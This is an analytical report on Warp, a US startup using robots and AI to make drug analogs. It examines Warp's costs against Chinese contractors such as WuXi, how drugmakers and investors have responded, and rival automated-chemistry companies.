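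A Chinese contractor could make Warp's task harder by automating only part of its work. Suppose the Chinese team in the example spends another $250,000 a year on automated purification and weighing, and its ten chemists deliver 50% more compounds as a result. Its price could fall from $867 to $756. At a 75% success rate, the American robotic lab would then have to run at full capacity to match that price. A 20% cut in the Chinese FTE rate would lower the price slightly more, and WuXi could afford to offer that cut to customers whose drugs it hopes to manufacture later.

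Chinese companies could also copy the robotic lab. If the equipment cost the same in both countries, but ten employees in China cost $800,000 instead of $2 million and the facilities cost half as much, a Chinese robotic lab with the same output would make compounds for $640 each, compared with $867 in California. The difference would be $227 per compound, down from $1,000 when people do the work. Some customers might pay that much more to avoid political risk or keep their data out of China. Automation could therefore help Warp even if its rivals adopt it just as quickly, because it makes wages a smaller part of the price.

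Chinese contractors have so far kept their advantage despite considerable political pressure. Two days after the Pentagon put WuXi on its list in June 2026, Cui Cui, who leads Asian healthcare research at the investment bank Jefferies, predicted "minimal impact" because multinational drugmakers still preferred China for its low costs. Cui expected drugmakers to care more about saving money as drug prices came under pressure and major medicines lost their patents. WuXi's Hong Kong shares fell 3.7% the day after the Pentagon listed the company and recovered part of the loss the next morning (Zhang, 2026, *Chinese pharmaceutical firms' cost advantages trump Pentagon blacklist*).

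Some American customers reacted more strongly than this forecast implied and pulled back from WuXi within weeks. Cui was writing about multinationals, which can absorb political risk more easily than a small biotech that relies on government funding. Such a biotech might pay Warp a premium, but Warp would need many of them to keep a robotic lab busy.

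## How have drug companies, investors, rivals and officials responded?

Investors have publicly supported Warp much more than anyone else has. No customer had been publicly named by early December 2026, and the early coverage of the launch quotes neither WuXi AppTec nor any federal official about the company. Drug companies have grown more wary of Chinese contractors since 2024, but as a group they still buy a lot from them. Those that want an automated alternative can also choose among several of Warp's rivals, at least one of which was filling orders before Warp launched.

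### The case Warp's investors make

Navin Chaddha, whose firm, Mayfield, owns part of Warp, has made the fullest public argument for the company. In the blog post that Kumar summarizes, he argues that AI can design new molecules, but a design becomes useful only when scientists can make it, test it and learn from the result. If he is right, better design software will increase demand for labs.

The COVID Moonshot partly supports his argument, since it collected more than 18,000 designs and made about 2,400 compounds. But better software could also reduce demand. The developers of INS018_055, the drug designed with generative AI, needed fewer than 80 compounds. If demand does rise, Chinese contractors will benefit too, so the argument is a better reason to invest in chemistry labs generally than in Warp.

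Chaddha also praises the founders for their "clear understanding of customer pain points". Investors who have just bought shares in a company can be expected to praise its founders, and only one of these four, Solomon Reisberg, came from drug chemistry.

Adam Bain, another supporter, has a similar interest. He co-founded 01 Advisors, a venture firm that Nexithon Technologies lists among Warp's investors. Bain and Kevin Weil were both senior executives at Twitter, which gives Bain some basis for judging Weil as a manager but little for judging whether a robot can purify an analog.

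Investors offered Warp more money than it had set out to raise in the funding round, according to Nexithon Technologies. Lightspeed and 18 others took part. Some of their enthusiasm was probably for AI in biology as a whole, since Chai Discovery, which builds models that predict molecular structures, had raised $400 million in July.

If investors valued Warp at four times its yearly revenue, as they might a mature contract lab, it would need about $216 million a year to be worth $865 million. At $867 per compound, the Chinese price in the earlier example, it would have to sell about 250,000 compounds a year, or 60% of what WuXi delivered in 2025. If investors paid ten times revenue because they expected fast growth, Warp would still need to sell about 100,000. Its backers are therefore probably counting on something besides cheap analogs, such as higher prices for American work or AI models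 that are valuable in their own right.

### Doubts about the robots and the business

The early launch coverage quotes no outside medicinal chemist or biotech executive on Warp. The most specific doubts come from two sources with less direct expertise. One is O'Shei, a technologist who teaches mobile-app development at a university in Paris, and the other is an unsigned commentary from Nexithon Technologies.

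O'Shei likes the idea of using experiments to produce data for AI, but he doubts the hardware. He contrasts chemistry with pick-and-place automation, in which a robot repeatedly moves similar objects between known positions. In a chemistry lab, liquids vary in thickness, some reagents are sensitive, and yields are hard to predict. The published experiments largely support his doubts.

He is less convincing about demand. He writes that the BIOSECURE Act pressures American biotechs to move their synthesis back to the United States, but a biotech that depends on investors' money can keep buying its analogs from China and may feel little pressure to pay Warp more.

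Nexithon Technologies is more concerned with Warp's business model. Contract research firms profit from cheap labor and from keeping their staff busy. Warp plans to sell the same service at a better margin by using robots. Nexithon warns that if the robots underperform, Warp will be an expensive chemistry shop "with a software story attached".

The same commentary says that chemists will have to trust the automation with real customer programs, not only with demonstrations. In a demonstration, a company can choose a familiar molecule and repeat the run until it works, but a customer's project may depend on 50 milligrams of an intermediate that took three weeks to make. A chemist who has seen a robot spill one such sample will probably do the next transfer by hand, and Warp then pays for both the chemist and the idle robot.

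Andres Bran, who co-founded the competing startup b12 Labs after a doctorate in AI and chemistry, has a related worry about the whole field. He calls automation the future of chemistry, but writes in b12's profile on the website of its backer, Y Combinator, that "integration and human operability is the hidden demon nobody talks about". He means getting instruments from different makers to work together and making the combined system usable by ordinary chemists. Bran sells a solution to this problem, so he has a reason to emphasize it, but Warp will face it too because its plan combines robotic arms, analytical instruments, cameras and AI models.

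### WuXi and Washington

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 names WuXi AppTec as an example of the contractors whose work Warp wants to move to the United States, but includes no comment from WuXi. A reply from WuXi would publicize a very small competitor.

No comment on Warp by a member of Congress or a serving federal official had surfaced by early December. The closest example is Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, who is listed among those who posted about the launch. He no longer held that office in October. South China Morning Post's *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position* (2026) reported on June 7 that he would leave, and The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund* reported that he left that month.

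The Information also reports that he was raising about $500 million to invest in growth- and later-stage companies. He is not among Warp's named investors, but anything he wrote about the launch came from a private citizen entering the venture business, so it doesn't represent the administration's view.

Officials have supported the general aim of doing more biotechnology in the United States. John Moolenaar, the chair of the House committee on China, complained in October about American laboratories going empty. Such statements could help Warp win customers, but they do not commit the government to buying from Warp or subsidizing its customers.

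### What drug companies have done about Chinese contractors

Drug companies began reconsidering their Chinese suppliers more than two years before Warp launched. In July 2024, while Congress was debating an early version of the BIOSECURE Act, the consultancy L.E.K. published a survey of life sciences companies. Sami (2024), in *Biosecure Act leaves biopharmas less confident in Chinese partners*, reports that the survey found American companies' confidence in working with Chinese ones had dropped by 30% to 50%, and that Chinese contract manufacturers fared worst.

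According to Fierce Pharma's *BIOSECURE Act hurts US biopharma industry's confidence in Chinese partners*, 68% of respondents also said they were already adjusting their operations because of those worries. The adjustments included setting stricter legal requirements for Chinese partners, running background checks on existing ones, and finding partners in other countries, so the 68% could include companies that left all their chemistry at WuXi and only added a clause to the contract.

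About 50% to 60% of the American drugmakers surveyed said that within three years, or by mid-2027, they probably would not be working with Chinese firms on clinical development, contract research or contract manufacturing.

WuXi's accounts show no sign of customers leaving on that scale. Its revenue from American customers rose by about a third in 2025, the year after the survey. Its total revenue in the first half of 2026 was 64% of its revenue for all of 2025. But most of the growth came from manufacturing, and a drug company could move its discovery chemistry elsewhere while buying more of its active ingredients from WuXi.

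The number of new compounds WuXi delivers is a better measure of its discovery work. It fell by about 9% in 2025, then recovered roughly half of that in the 12 months to June 2026. Some American customers may have moved work elsewhere. But the count covers customers in every country, and it could also have fallen because biotechs had less money or ordered more difficult molecules. Even if politics caused the entire drop, WuXi kept more than nine-tenths of the work.

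The clearest departures were by several customers that pulled back from WuXi after the Pentagon listed it in June 2026. A judge blocked the listing in August, but it isn't publicly known whether any of these customers returned.

Companies that used Chinese contractors had practical reasons to stay with them. In March 2024, BioCentury polled such companies on what it would take to replace the contractors.

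| Question | Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| How hard would it be to replace the services? | Extremely difficult | 56 of 106 (53%) |
| | Somewhat challenging but manageable | 43 of 106 (41%) |
| How would switching affect your drug development? | Substantial slowdown | 67 of 105 (64%) |
| | Minor slowdown | 29 of 105 (28%) |
| | No slowdown | 9 of 105 (9%) |

These answers cover manufacturing as well as chemistry, so a company that buys only analogs would probably be less worried. One respondent said that American companies were "too dependent on WuXi" and should diversify whatever Congress did. Another expected to find a replacement without much trouble unless everyone needed one at once, in which case small companies would lose out to larger ones.

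In the June 2026 survey that Pharma Manufacturing reported, American leaders compared the United States and China on 35 measures. Their answers reflect their opinions of Chinese industry and do not show where their organizations buy chemistry services.

Legal uncertainty makes it reasonable for drug companies to add a second supplier while keeping their current one. In August 2026, DLA Piper still considered it unclear whether companies would get five years to wind down existing contracts with a contractor on the Pentagon's list. A company that does not know whether it has five years or 60 days may want another lab that already knows its chemistry.

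For analogs, this kind of insurance is fairly cheap. Suppose a startup needs 300 analogs and orders 30 from an American lab at $1,867 each, the price in the earlier example, and the rest from a Chinese contractor at $867 each. The total bill rises from about $260,000 to $290,000. If the Chinese supply stopped, the American chemists would already have working recipes for part of the series. Suppose that saved the startup two months, at $500,000 a month in operating costs. The extra $30,000 would then be worth paying if the chance of an interruption during the project was above 3%.

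This may be the easiest sale for Warp to make, but orders of this size would not fill a robotic lab's capacity. Ten chemists making 1,500 compounds a year could serve 50 such customers. The example lab matched Chinese prices at 7,500 compounds a year. To sell that many, Warp would need 250 such customers, or 25 that sent it whole programs.

L.E.K. Consulting noted in 2024 that contractors outside China, including Evotec and Fujifilm Diosynth, were reportedly receiving more inquiries. Evotec, a German company, does discovery chemistry and could take the kind of work Warp wants. Fujifilm Diosynth mainly manufactures biologics, so its new inquiries would not have come from companies looking for analogs. Companies that inquire also haven't committed to switching, and some might request European quotes mostly to negotiate a better price in China.

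India is probably the more serious competitor for customers who want to leave China but care about cost. There is no reliable public count of American lead-optimization programs that have moved there since 2025.

**Bringing the work in-house.** Large drugmakers have announced American projects, mainly for manufacturing. In February 2025, Eli Lilly said it would spend $27 billion on four new American plants, three of them for active ingredients. Such plants reduce a company's dependence on foreign factories but don't give its medicinal chemists any more analogs. For a small biotech, an in-house lab would bring back the fixed costs it avoided by outsourcing, so a second contractor is usually more realistic.

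### Rival automated labs

Warp has more money than most companies that offer similar work, but some of them started earlier. The table lists the closest rivals first. The funding figures are the latest known rounds or totals, so some companies may have raised more since.

| Company | Type of work | Funding | Customers and operating status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp | Making and testing analogs | $215 million, October 2026 | No named customers; about 20 employees at launch; robotic workcells planned |
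| Onepot | Small molecules to order, from a limited set of reactions | $13 million, November 2025 | Has filled orders of 30 to 52 compounds |
| Excelsior Sciences | Automated small-molecule synthesis from standard blocks | $95 million | Starting with drug discovery |
| Chemify | Designing and making molecules with programmable machines | Over $50 million, October 2025 | First automated site launched in June 2025; works with Dewpoint Therapeutics |
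| b12 Labs | Making molecules that AI has designed | Backed by Y Combinator; amount not public | Offers synthesis; fully autonomous labs are a long-term goal |
| Medra | Robots and AI for experiments, mostly in biology | $52 million, December 2025 | About a hundred robotic arms in its lab |
| Lila Sciences | AI and automated labs for biology, chemistry and materials | $550 million in total by October 2025 | Labs operating |

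Onepot is the most direct comparison because it also sells small molecules from South San Francisco and has published delivery times. A customer who needs 50 compounds that can be made with onepot's seven reactions can already expect them in about two weeks. Human chemists, who can attempt almost any reaction, will do most of the synthesis for Warp's early customers. Warp's initial advantage over onepot will therefore be the range of reactions its chemists can attempt, and its robots will add to that advantage only if they can handle chemistry that onepot's can't.

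Excelsior is trying to make the chemistry easier for machines by building molecules from standard components it calls "smart bloccs". It also talks about reshoring. In *Excelsior raises $95 million to rethink small-molecule chemistry for the AI era*, Corona describes a system intended to make and evaluate enough molecules for an AI to learn from the results, which is close to Warp's own ambition. Excelsior can make a customer's molecule only if the blocks can form it. Training robots to work like chemists, as Warp does, could in principle cover more structures, but the robots would have much more to learn.

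Excelsior also plans to handle later stages of drug development than Warp. Its chief executive, Michael Foley, told Chemical Industry Journal that its platform is the first to combine discovery with scale-up. If the platform works as he describes, a customer could keep the same supplier as its drug advances, which is one of the main attractions of WuXi. Excelsior could also earn money from the larger orders, while Warp would have to hand a successful compound to another supplier.

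Chemify grew out of the University of Glasgow group that built the Chemputer. It plans a network of automated sites, including one in Silicon Valley, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *Turning molecule making into a digital workflow*. The Silicon Valley site would compete with Warp for local customers and staff. Chemify also designs molecules, including for Dewpoint Therapeutics, according to GEN. A biotech with few chemists of its own might want that help. A company that has a strong design team and wants to keep its ideas private would have more reason to choose Warp, which leaves design to its customers.

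Medra and Lila compete with Warp more for investors and engineers than for orders of analogs. Medra's robots mostly operate instruments for biology, and a drug company could use them to test molecules that Warp had made. Medra justifies its business much as Weil does, by arguing that AI for science lacks data. In its September 2025 launch announcement, Medra pointed out that AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, learned from structures that scientists had collected over nearly 50 years. Yet those structures amounted to only 0.3% of the data behind the largest AI models.

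Medra uses the comparison to show how slowly scientific data accumulates. It also suggests that a scientific model may not need enormous amounts of data if the records are consistent and directly relevant to the question. AlphaFold2 had such data because protein scientists had long deposited their structures in a shared public database in a standard format. Warp's records will come from many customers' unrelated molecules, and the company may not be free to combine them.

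Lila, which has raised more than twice as much money as Warp, wants AI to generate and test scientific ideas in several fields, whereas Warp makes molecules that its customers choose. Which approach helps drug development more depends partly on what is slowing it. Nangia (2025), in *Lila Sciences*, writes that the industry's research productivity has been flat apart from surges such as the COVID vaccines and the new obesity drugs, because each success leaves fewer easy targets. If the shortage of good targets is the main problem, a cheaper supply of analogs will help companies finish existing projects sooner but won't help them choose which disease protein to try next.
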